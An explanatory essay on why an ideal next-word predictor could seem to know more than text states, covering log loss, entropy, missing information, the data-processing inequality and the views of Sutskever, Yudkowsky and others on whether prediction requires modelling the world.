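# Why a perfect next-word predictor would seem to know more than text contains

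## How next-word prediction works and what "ideal" can mean

A language model is a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The chatbots that have become popular since late 2022 run on large language models, which are neural networks fitted to enormous collections of text. People disagree about what follows from predicting words well. Suppose a predictor could use everything bearing on the next word, including the text so far, who is speaking, what that person wants, what is going on in the room, and facts that nobody has written down. It would seldom be wrong, and someone reading its guesses would think it knew things that no text states.

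"Ideal" can refer to quite different predictors, so whether we can learn anything from this about actual language models depends a good deal on which one we mean. To distinguish them, we need some vocabulary and a little information theory.

### Tokens, prefixes and probabilities

Strictly speaking, language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, tokens and words mostly coincide, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe the automatic procedure that builds the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens. It starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new entry until the list reaches the chosen size. Because the single characters stay on the list, the model can handle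 any string, including a name nobody has used before.

The prefix is the text before the token being predicted, as far back as the predictor's input extends. For current models, that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens. The prefix can come from more than one writer. In a chat, it contains the operator's instructions, the user's question and any part of the answer the model has already produced.

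Given a prefix, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the prefix "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, though a real vocabulary has far more than four tokens. The network first computes a score for each token, which can be negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of their textbook, lists the scores for this example as 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

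To produce text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. Picking is separate from prediction, so a prediction can be as good as possible even if the program picks a different token from the one a human writer would have written.

### Log loss

Predictions that consist of probabilities are usually scored by log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Counting wrong guesses is a crude measure, as Serrano and colleagues point out, because a model would get no credit for ranking the right word a close second.

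log loss = −log₂ p(token that came)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At 0.95 it is 0.07 bits, and at 0.01 it is 6.6 bits. If a token with probability zero occurred, the loss would be infinite. In the example above, the loss is 1.18 bits for "all" and 3.64 bits for "that". Many papers use natural logarithms instead and give the loss in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. Others report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 2 means the model does as well, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

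Average log loss is lowest when a predictor's stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so overconfidence and excessive caution both increase it. Suppose a certain token comes next exactly half the time. A predictor that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A predictor that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits when the token appears and 4.3 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 2.2.

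Training uses the same quantity. At each position in the corpus, the network receives the preceding text and outputs probabilities for the next token. An algorithm computes the loss on the token that actually comes next, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss. No human has to label the data, because the text supplies the right answers.

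### Entropy and the value of extra information

Even with the right probabilities the loss does not vanish, because several tokens may really be possible. Entropy is the average log loss that remains for a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over all possible values x

If the four probabilities in the "thanks for" example were the true ones, the entropy would be 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four tokens were equally likely. The entropy is called a floor because no predictor with the same input can have a lower average loss. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was trying to measure the entropy of English around 1950.

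What a predictor has to go on changes the floor. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about one thing once another is known, and for next tokens and prefixes it looks like this:

H(next | prefix) = −Σ p(prefix, next) log₂ p(next | prefix)

The sum runs over all combinations of prefix and next token, so common prefixes count for more than rare ones. Now let Z stand for the hidden circumstances, meaning everything that influences the next word and is not in the prefix: the speaker, the intention, the situation, the facts. A predictor that has Z as well faces the floor H(next | prefix, Z). The difference between the two floors is the conditional mutual information:

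I(next; Z | prefix) = H(next | prefix) − H(next | prefix, Z)

In words, it is the average number of bits by which knowing the hidden circumstances would improve prediction for someone who already has the prefix. We can call it the "missing information." It is zero when, given the prefix, the circumstances are irrelevant to the next token. It can never be negative, because a predictor with the additional information could always ignore it and give the same probabilities as before, so its best average loss cannot be higher.

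Extra information reduces a predictor's uncertainty only on average, and a particular piece of news can increase it. Suppose a shopkeeper's message begins "Tomorrow we are", and the next word is either "open" or "closed". Nine times out of ten, tomorrow is an ordinary working day and the next word is certain to be "open". Otherwise it is a public holiday, and the two words are equally likely. Without knowing which kind of day it is, the right probability for "open" is 0.95, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. Learning that tomorrow is a holiday raises the entropy to one bit, while learning that it is an ordinary day lowers it to zero. Since ordinary days are nine times as common, the average entropy after learning the kind of day is 0.1 bits, so the missing information is about 0.19 bits.

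### Three predictors

The full predictor is the one in the thought experiment. It conditions on the prefix and on all the hidden circumstances:

p(next | prefix, Z)

Its average loss is H(next | prefix, Z), which need not be zero. The shopkeeper's holiday looks like a coin toss only because the description of the circumstances included nothing beyond the calendar. Adding the staff rota and the shop's finances may remove much of the uncertainty. How much remains depends on how much Z includes and on whether the world itself is partly random.

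The ideal text-only predictor has nothing but the prefix and makes the best possible use of it. It averages over the circumstances, weighting each by how probable the prefix makes it:

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(next | prefix, z) × p(z | prefix), summed over all possible circumstances z

For the shopkeeper, the sum is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. This predictor is right to give "open" 95 percent even on the eve of a holiday, because its probabilities are correct for anyone who has read only those three words. Its average loss equals the minimum, H(next | prefix).

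The trained model is an actual network with weights θ:

p_θ(next | prefix)

It has the same kind of input as the ideal text-only predictor, but its probabilities come from a finite corpus and a finite amount of computation. The numbers are large (Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights, has 405 billion parameters and saw over 15 trillion tokens in training), yet no theorem guarantees that a network of that size has arrived at the right probabilities for every prefix. Wherever it has not, its average loss lies above the floor. The average losses therefore come in a fixed order:

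full predictor ≤ ideal text-only predictor ≤ trained model

The distances between these three distributions have different causes. Better training, a larger network or more text can bring a trained model closer to the ideal text-only predictor. The ideal text-only predictor differs from the full predictor because it lacks information about the circumstances, so that distance shrinks only if the input includes more of them. *The Need for an External Observer Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) starts from the same three distributions to argue that text alone is often not enough.

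### What "trained on all data" could mean

People sometimes describe the ideal predictor as a model trained on "all data", which can mean at least three things, each leading to different conclusions.

"Ideal" could mean training on all text ever written, which is far more than any existing corpus contains. Developers work mainly from snapshots of the public web, add books and other selected material, and filter out a good deal. Much writing never becomes public. Serrano and colleagues give the example of recommendation letters, whose authors expect almost nobody to read them. Even a complete archive would show who wrote a sentence, and in what situation, only where some text happened to reveal it. The archive would also be finite. Most long prefixes would occur in it once or never, so a model could not just look up how often each continuation follows and would have to generalize from other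 passages. A model trained on all text would therefore not necessarily be the ideal text-only predictor, though it should come closer than today's models do.

A more generous reading adds each text's author, date, place and addressee, and perhaps sound and video of the moment of writing. A model could then learn how the next word depends on the recorded part of Z. It would still have no direct access to an intention the writer kept private or to the contents of a drawer no one opened.

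The most demanding reading of "all data" is every fact, recorded or not. No such dataset could exist, so "trained on all data" is here a stipulation about what information the predictor has. The thought experiment needs this reading, but even then training alone is not enough.

### What a model has learned and what it is shown

Training shapes a model's weights. When the model is in use, the weights normally stay fixed and only the input changes. Jurafsky and Martin note that learning from examples in a prompt changes the context and the activity in the network but not the weights, and that its effects are gone when the conversation ends.

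The prefix "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has the same correct continuation whoever writes it, so a model can learn "Virginia Woolf" in training and need nothing further. The correct continuation of "My sister's name is" depends on the writer. Millions of people might write those four words, so even a model trained on every family register in the world could do no better than assign each name a probability based on how common it is among sisters. The registers would become useful if the writer's full name and birthplace appeared earlier in the prefix.

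A model can store facts that hold for everyone in its weights, but facts about a particular case help only if something in the input indicates which case it is. The full predictor must therefore receive Z, or enough information to infer Z, when it predicts. A claim about an "ideal" predictor is incomplete unless it specifies both the data the predictor learned from and the input it receives when it predicts.

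### Pretraining and post-training

The training described above, on a large general corpus, is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, which is not always what a user wants. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore add post-training. In instruction tuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but in good responses to instructions. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. A further stage rewards correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics. These last two stages train the model toward a different target from the frequencies in a corpus, so the comparison with an ideal predictor of text fits a model best at the end of pretraining.

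## The argument step by step, with a worked example

The thought experiment becomes an argument about language models in six steps:

1. Words have causes. What people write next depends on who they are, what they want, what has happened to them and what they believe.
2. Most of these causes are not in the prefix.
3. Each cause added to the input lowers the entropy of the next word, on average, or leaves it unchanged.
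4. With all the causes in the input, the next word is nearly fixed.
5. An observer who saw only the text and the predictions would credit the predictor with knowledge that nobody had stated.
6. Language models are approximations of such a predictor.

The last step is the disputed one. The first five describe a predictor that nobody can build, so a reader could accept them all without concluding anything about existing systems.

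### From causes to a nearly fixed word

It is close to common sense that words have causes outside the text, and theories of communication usually start there. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat an utterance as the product of what the speaker means and the context, which also influences what the speaker means. One of their examples, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" to his coworkers. The word names a slab, but he means that someone should bring him one. He can leave out the rest because everybody on the site knows what he is doing. Speakers often leave unsaid what the context makes clear, so text tends to lack information that its writers and first readers shared.

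Some information that seems hidden is just earlier in the text. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes a scene in a bar. A predictor that has only the last few words can't tell that the scene is in a bar, so the sentence might continue with "three course menu" as far as it can tell. The paper offers two ways to model this. Words from much earlier in a document can become relevant again, or each document can have its own latent context that changes the probabilities throughout. A longer prefix solves the problem if an earlier sentence mentioned the bar, but it doesn't help with a circumstance that the writer never hinted at.

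Step 3 follows from the fact that missing information is never negative. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works out how much a predictor loses when a cause is missing. A predictor that cannot tell several states of the world apart has to average over them, as the ideal text-only predictor does. For any one state, the resulting loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much worse the predictor does by using the average instead of that state's own probabilities. Averaged over the states, this loss equals the missing information. It is zero only if all the states the predictor confuses give the same next-token probabilities after practically every prefix that occurs. A cause can therefore be real and still be useless for prediction, because the rest of the input already reveals what it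 would add.

No theorem shows that the next word is nearly fixed once all the causes are in the input. Authors in this area tend to assume either this or the opposite. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) divides the uncertainty left in a task into a part that more context could remove and a part that depends on taste or judgement. The formula has no third term for chance, so Majumdar assumes that the complete context would settle the output. Corielli instead constructs a model where, in one circumstance, the next token is a fair coin toss even for a predictor that knows everything relevant.

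Majumdar's category of taste covers tasks such as creative writing, where the right output depends on the reader. It matters less for the full predictor, which only has to guess the word that a particular writer chose. Readers' tastes affect that word only to the extent that the writer had them in mind.

### A reply about a patient

A relative asks a nurse how a patient is, and the nurse replies "better" or "worse". The patient has improved with probability 0.6. If she has, the nurse says "better" with probability 0.95. If she has not, the nurse still says "better" with probability 0.1, perhaps out of kindness.

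A predictor with no information about this patient can rely only on how common each reply is. The probability of "better" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61, so always guessing "better" is right 61 percent of the time. Assigning "better" a probability of 0.61 gives an average log loss of 0.965 bits, barely below the 1 bit for a coin toss.

With the patient's condition added to its input, the predictor guesses "better" if she has improved and "worse" if she has not, and is right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 93 percent of the time. The entropy of the reply is 0.286 bits when she has improved and 0.469 bits when she has not, for a weighted average of 0.359 bits. Adding her condition therefore reduces the entropy by 0.605 bits for a predictor with no other information. The remaining uncertainty comes from the nurse's other reasons for choosing a word, and step 4 amounts to the claim that most of it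 would disappear if the predictor had those reasons in its input too.

In practice a predictor is more likely to have a hint. Suppose that earlier in the conversation the nurse may have remarked that the patient ate breakfast. The nurse makes this remark with probability 0.8 if the patient has improved and 0.2 if she has not. The remark and the reply are independent given her condition, meaning that someone who already knew how she was would learn nothing more about the reply from hearing about breakfast. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she has improved once the nurse has made the remark, and the probability of "better" follows from that:

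p(improved | remark) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.857

p("better" | remark) = 0.857 × 0.95 + 0.143 × 0.1 = 0.829

If the nurse doesn't mention breakfast, the probability that the patient has improved drops to 0.273 and the probability of "better" to 0.332. A predictor whose only input is whether the nurse mentions breakfast should therefore guess "better" if the nurse does and "worse" otherwise. The nurse mentions breakfast in 56 percent of conversations, so these guesses are right 0.56 × 0.829 + 0.44 × 0.668 = 76 percent of the time.

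| What the predictor has | Correct guesses | Average log loss | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how common each reply is | 61% | 0.965 bits | 0.605 bits |
| Whether the nurse mentioned breakfast | 76% | 0.774 bits | 0.414 bits |
| The patient's condition | 93% | 0.359 bits | 0 |

The predictor has inferred, with some uncertainty, that the patient has improved, although nobody in the conversation has said so. This is because breakfast is relevant to the reply only through what it indicates about her condition. Someone who used the same remark to guess her condition would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without it. Knowing her actual condition would give the predictor a further 0.414 bits of information.

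In a world this small, a predictor could reach the same 76 percent by counting how often "better" follows a mention of breakfast, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a patient. We can therefore tell from good predictions what information a predictor has used, but not how it has used it.

Correct probabilities can still mislead in a particular case. In 8 percent of conversations, the nurse mentions breakfast although the patient has not improved. The predictor then gives "better" 83 percent, while anyone who knew the patient's condition would give it 10 percent. Corielli proves that this can happen to an ideal text-only predictor. The proof uses a sequence that either alternates strictly between two tokens or consists of coin tosses. If the tosses alternate for a while, the best available prediction is that they will probably keep alternating.

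Further evidence corrects the error only if it is reliable enough. In Corielli's model, a report that contradicts the text outweighs it exactly when the probability that such reports are correct exceeds the probability of the wrong state given the text. For the patient, that threshold is 85.7 percent. If a chart that is right 80 percent of the time shows no improvement, the predictor would still assign a 60 percent probability to her having improved.

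Consider next the observer in step 5, who compares transcripts with predictions. With nothing but the remark to go on, no predictor can average more than 76 percent. If one scores 93 percent over thousands of conversations, it must have information from outside them, and it is reasonable to credit it with unstated knowledge. An observer who has missed the significance of breakfast may say the same about a predictor that scores 76 percent, because 61 percent looks like the limit. That predictor has no outside source and has only made better use of the conversation than the observer did. (Neither score settles whether the predictor understands anything: with the condition as input, two stored probabilities are enough to reach 93 percent.)

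### What text states and what it carries

"More than text contains" seems to fit both predictors because "contains" can mean either "states" or "carries". A text states a fact if some passage asserts it. A collection of texts carries a fact to the extent that having the texts reduces uncertainty about it, even if no passage asserts it. In information theory, the texts carry I(fact; texts) bits about the fact, and they carry it completely if H(fact | texts) = 0.

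Texts can together imply a fact that none of them states. Suppose one letter says that the key is in the same drawer as the passport, and another letter, by a different person, says that the passport is in the left-hand drawer. Someone who had only one of the letters would not know where the key is, but someone who had both could work out that it is in the left-hand drawer.

More often, texts only make a fact probable. The nurse is four times as likely to mention breakfast if the patient has improved, so the remark multiplies the odds of improvement by four, from 3:2 to 6:1. Suppose there are two other remarks, one that the patient asked for her glasses and one that she complained about the food. Suppose also that each is just as informative as the first, and that all three are independent given her condition. Together they raise the odds to 96:1, a probability of about 99 percent, even though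 none of them is about whether she has improved. But if three websites copy the same report about breakfast, the odds stay at 6:1, because the copies add no new evidence.

Some facts have no effect on text. Dalla Riva calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities after every possible prefix, so no amount of text is enough to tell them apart. In a milder case, some text would reveal the difference, but the difference doesn't affect what follows the prefixes in a given training corpus. A model can then reach the lowest possible training loss without distinguishing the two states, and later do badly on a task that depends on the difference.

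### The data-processing inequality

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much a model's output can carry. It applies when one thing influences another only by way of a third:

world → inputs → output

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; inputs)

The proof is short. The information that inputs and output together carry about the world can be split in two ways:

I(world; inputs, output) = I(world; inputs) + I(world; output | inputs)

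I(world; inputs, output) = I(world; output) + I(world; inputs | output)

The last term in the upper line is zero because the output is connected to the world only through the inputs. The last term in the lower line cannot be negative. The output therefore carries no more information about the world than the inputs do.

A language model's inputs are its corpus, its prompt and its design, and the statement would be false if any of them were left out. The prompt "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" does not contain the answer, but the corpus does, and the model's weights encode it. Design has to cover everything else that people or the world contribute, including the architecture, the preferences of the people who rated responses, and the results of automatic checks in post-training. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar point about synthetic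 data, the text that models generate for training. The inequality limits a pipeline that only recycles a model's own distribution. Adding a verifier, an environment or another outside signal gives the pipeline an additional source and raises the limit accordingly. Random numbers do not count as a source unless they are correlated with something in the world.

In the patient example, the uncertainty about her condition is 0.971 bits at the outset and 0.703 bits, on average, for someone who has listened for the remark. The remark therefore carries 0.268 bits about her condition, and anything a program computes from the remark alone can carry at most that much. Suppose the ideal text-only predictor writes the reply itself, picking "better" or "worse" according to its probabilities. Transcripts with generated replies would then look just like real ones, because each reply would follow each remark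 as often as it does in the real ones. But the nurse's reply carries 0.605 bits about the patient's condition, while the generated reply carries only 0.065, all of which was already in the remark.

Majumdar uses the inequality to define a task's reliability ceiling, the share of the output's uncertainty that the input can resolve. For the nurse's reply, the remark resolves 0.191 of 0.965 bits, so the ceiling is 20 percent. With her condition as input, it rises to 63 percent. These figures are not success rates, since a ceiling of 20 percent is compatible with 76 percent correct guesses. Majumdar also shows that examples in the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results can raise the ceiling because they add to the input.

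Cheng and Cotterell tested a related limit on real language. Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun that the listener can infer from the situation. In a collection of about 905,000 short subtitles from Chinese television, a fifth had a dropped pronoun. They fed each subtitle to six models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small network to recover the intended pronoun from the models' internal activity. They calculated that no method could exceed about 93 percent accuracy from the subtitle alone. A simple rule, which uses the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", reached 85 percent, and the models did not do much better. Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that larger models might come closer to the limit. A model that also had the preceding dialogue would have more information, so the limit would be different.

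The inequality also ignores how much work it takes to extract information. The product of two large primes fully determines both factors, but that is little help to someone without the time to find them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from the rules and self-play, without human data. By Shannon's measure it learned next to nothing, because the rules already determine what good play is. They consider this clearly wrong and propose a new measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

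Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are more sceptical about language models, but they agree that the inequality only sets an upper limit. It does not determine which part of the available information a finite procedure can extract.

How much the ceiling restricts a model therefore depends on the subject. The axioms of a theory already imply its theorems, so a model trained on a corpus that includes the axioms could find a proof nobody has written without exceeding the ceiling. The ceiling is much more restrictive for a particular fact, such as what the patient had for breakfast. If nothing in the corpus, the prompt or the model's design bears on that fact, no amount of computation will produce more than a guess.

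### Why the argument seems stronger than it is

A predictor given the patient's condition as input has information that can't be inferred from the conversation, whereas one given only the conversation can infer things that are implied but not stated. People describe both as knowing more than text contains, and step 6 is most persuasive when they confuse the two. The case of the full predictor leads to the impressive conclusion that almost nothing about the speaker or the situation would remain hidden, and trained models provide real examples of inferring something unstated. Together they suggest a system that is partway to knowing everything relevant.

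Suppose developers train larger and larger models on conversations like the nurse's, and the average loss falls from 0.9 bits to 0.8. This trend cannot continue to 0.359 bits, because the loss cannot fall below 0.774 bits without information about the patient's condition, however large the network becomes. To remove the other 0.414 bits, someone would have to put her condition in the prompt.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training data. These laws describe how closely a model approaches the best predictor of its training distribution, but they don't cover information the distribution never contained. The paper applies the data-processing inequality to a record and a verbal description of it. No output computed from the description alone can remove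 the uncertainty that the description leaves about the record. The paper also addresses the objection that one could put the record itself in the prompt. The inequality permits this because the record is then one of the inputs.

The same ambiguity can make a sceptical argument seem stronger than it is. Even if one description omits part of a record, a model trained on many descriptions may know more than that one states. Different writers describe overlapping parts of the world, and one may supply what another left out, as the two letters about the key did. The limit applies to all the texts taken together.

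A more careful version of step 6 is that language models approximate the ideal text-only predictor. This is still a substantial claim, particularly if predicting text well requires modelling what produced it, as the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky hold. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives it some theoretical support. The paper assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, along with some technical conditions it describes as standard in its field. Under these assumptions, training on next-token prediction leads to internal representations close to the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. After the remark about breakfast, a network that fitted the theory would represent an 86 percent probability that the patient has improved, while only the nurse would know whether she has.

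## The first view: predicting text well requires modelling what produced it

One way to predict words is to work out what caused them. According to the first view, this is the only way to predict them beyond a certain level of accuracy. If so, a network that comes close enough to the ideal text-only predictor must contain some model of the people and events behind the text, even though it has only ever received text.

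### Text as a projection of the world

The best-known advocate is Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief scientist in 2023. He explained the view that March in a talk with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI launched its model GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In an edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he grants that a network trained to predict the next word seems, on the surface, to learn only statistical correlations. But he says that to compress those correlations really well, the network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, because text is "a projection of the world".

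Compressing text is nearly the same task as predicting it. A program can use a predictor to store a text in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it, so a predictor with half the loss gives a file about half as long. If a local newspaper prints the times of high tide every day, ten years of them make a long list. A formula for the tides, plus a few numbers describing the harbour, takes up much less space and also gives the times in next week's papers. The formula describes the sea and the moon, and someone could work it out from the newspaper alone.

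Sutskever's own example is a detective novel. As *Cosmic Conversations* retells it, the model has to name the murderer. The prefix is the whole book up to the point where the detective names the murderer, so the next word is a name. The model can predict from grammar that a name comes next, and the cast of characters might narrow it down to eight suspects. To do better, the model has to use the clues. If it gives all eight suspects equal probability, its loss on the name is 3 bits. If it has followed the plot and gives the murderer 90 percent, the loss is 0.15 bits.

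In a fair mystery, the clues are all in the prefix, so identifying the murderer is a task for the ideal text-only predictor, which doesn't need to be told the author's plans. There are simpler ways to get the loss below 3 bits, though, such as learning that the murderer in this kind of book is rarely the first person the police arrest. Solving the crime also saves only 2.85 bits, once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, which lowers the average loss by about 0.00003 bits per token. Many other improvements lower it more.

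A post on the forum LessWrong, *next token prediction is a misleading term* (2026), gives a simpler example. A maths textbook contains the words "Nine plus nine makes", and predicting "eighteen" requires knowing the maths "or at least memorising" it. A model can memorise this one sum, but the case for the first view depends on its being unable to memorise every sum that might appear in a textbook.

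With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prefixes of just 20 tokens. Even excluding gibberish, that is far too many for a table like the one that would work for the nurse's two replies, so a network that predicts new text well must have learned something more compact. That could be a model of the world, but it could also be a very large collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in some kinds of text.

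Sutskever thinks the rules of thumb stop being enough at some point. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a next-token predictor might match human performance but not surpass it, Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He said such insight could come from the data of ordinary people. Their thoughts, feelings and ideas cause their behaviour, and he believes a network could deduce all three from next-token prediction. He then imagined asking such a network what a person wiser than anyone alive would do. He didn't offer a proof, and he said the extrapolation should work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

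"Understanding" has two meanings in these statements. In the interview with Patel, it is something a network needs in order to predict well, which is a claim about what happens inside the network. In a talk at Stanford the following month, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever calls accurate prediction "the way you operationalize understanding", that is, the way you measure it. If prediction is the measure, then a network that predicts well understands by definition, and we learn nothing more about what happens inside it. The first claim is the interesting one, and it needs evidence beyond accurate predictions.

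At Stanford, Sutskever also argued that if artificial neurons aren't so different from biological ones, a large network that guesses the next word really well may be doing something not so different from what people do when they speak. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) also compares language models with the brain, using the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding. According to that theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its synapses when it is wrong, and this is how it builds a model of the world. If the theory is right, prediction has produced a world model at least once. But a brain predicts sensations, which depend on the world more directly than text does, and a person can move around to check those predictions.

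### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) uses a series of cases to argue that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer whose next token it predicts. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) This is the main argument against the natural assumption that a system trained on human writing can become at most as capable as the humans who wrote it.

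Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives a product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. Take the entry 8633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote it picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with pencil and paper. The predictor gets 8633 first and has to find a factor. Nearly all the difficulty is in predicting 89, because a simple division then gives 97. If the primes came first, the list would contain the same facts, but the predictor would only have to multiply. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage the factoring for primes of any significant size.

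His second case replaces multiplication with a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short, random-looking string of fixed length. Computing this hash is quick, but recovering an unknown text from it should be practically impossible if the function is good. A web page that lists hashes, each followed by the original text, is therefore easy to write but extremely hard to predict. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. The first network could make up a text, compute its hash and print the hash before the text. A predictor can't do this, because the hash is already on the page and the text has to match it.

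Other text reports events in the world, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about a certain day. The writers only had to observe what happened, but a predictor that has read a paper's methods section has to guess how the experiment came out, and perhaps no human is clever enough to do that reliably.

The only obstacle to predicting a list of primes is computation, but the text before a study's results usually leaves several outcomes possible. A predictor that understands pharmacology better will assign better probabilities to a drug's effect, but it can't work out which patients happened to enrol in the trial. Yudkowsky's argument works for both cases, as long as human writers and readers could still predict much better from the information they already have.

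Some text takes much longer to write than the predictor gets to predict it. A person can spend an hour writing and revising the lyrics for a rap battle. During pretraining, the network must predict each token in a single pass through its layers. Yudkowsky puts this at about 200 consecutive steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got".

Human error is a subtler case. Suppose a pupil who sometimes forgets to carry writes "47 + 38 =". The right answer is 85, and forgetting to carry gives 75. The pupil can make this mistake just by being careless, but predicting it requires knowing the right answer, knowing which wrong answer this kind of carelessness produces, and judging from the earlier sums how careless this pupil is. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who accurately reproduces a person's errors on stage without necessarily being as error-prone herself. Mistakes in a model's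 output can therefore be a poor guide to its abilities, since the model may be continuing a text whose author would have made them.

In the last case, somebody makes up nonsense words: "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three, may also have read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. He says GPTs are not at this level. The loss on "mongo" is 2.3 bits at that probability, compared with 23.5 bits if all five-letter strings are equally likely. The speaker did nothing clever to produce the word, so almost all the difficulty of predicting it lies in working out who is talking and what such a person would make up. But the social media history is an extra input, so this mind is partway to the full predictor, and part of its success comes from what it has read about the speaker.

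Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that the task of a GPT is harder than being an actual human, which he calls a "naked mathematical truth". Readers objected in the comments and in later reviews on LessWrong. One accepted the broader argument but called this step invalid, because comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. Predicting the retina's next signals well enough to get by as a typical human is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but predicting those signals perfectly is also beyond any human. Another commenter replied that he took the claim to mean that the task is harder than performing it as well as a human does, which is also true of playing chess or calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading.

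On that reading, a model that predicts every text exactly as well as the best human guesser would still have an average loss above the entropy floor. A better reasoner could predict some texts, like the list of small primes, more accurately from the same prefix. So the loss can keep falling as the model becomes more capable than the people who wrote its training data. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses this argument against the idea that the smartest human writers set a ceiling on a model's ability. Whether training actually takes a network past human level is a separate question, and according to the third view, we can infer little about the network that training produces from the best possible solution to a task.

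The title of Yudkowsky's post claims that GPTs *are* predictors, but one reviewer complained that the text supports only the smaller claim that they are trained on a prediction task. The same reviewer thought the question was losing practical importance by 2024, since developers were also training on synthetic data and human feedback.

Yudkowsky and Sutskever agree that good prediction requires modelling causes, but they disagree about what the result would be like. Sutskever expects something similar to what people do when they speak. Yudkowsky would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, because their task is different. He compares that task to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip. Someone who is good at this doesn't have a general ability to be like a handaxe plus a small extra ability to work out which one to be. On this account, a model that could reliably predict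 a frightened person would have to represent fear, but it wouldn't need to be afraid.

### From text back to its causes

If a network contains a model of the world, it still has to connect that model to the text it sees. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could work. It treats a language model as a model of the world together with "cameras", the channels through which parts of the world end up as training data. A prompt is something a camera has recorded. The model infers what kind of world would have produced that recording, then predicts what the same camera would record next.

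The backward step, from a text to its causes, can produce a result the user didn't intend. Suppose a user who wants a forecast writes a prompt that looks like the front page of a newspaper dated 2040. All the pages in the training data with dates far in the future were fiction, jokes or mistakes, so a model that infers the causes of the page will probably infer that somebody made it up, and continue it the way a novelist would. The prediction depends on who wrote the page, when and why, none of which is stated in the prompt.

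Hubinger and colleagues offer this view as a hypothesis about pretrained models. They list several alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics. They also consider the objection that simulating more of the world brings diminishing gains in accuracy. Simulating the writer of a sentence helps a lot, simulating the writer's colleagues helps a little, and simulating the traffic outside the office hardly helps, but each takes computation. A network with limited computation would then model the nearest causes of the text in some detail and the rest roughly.

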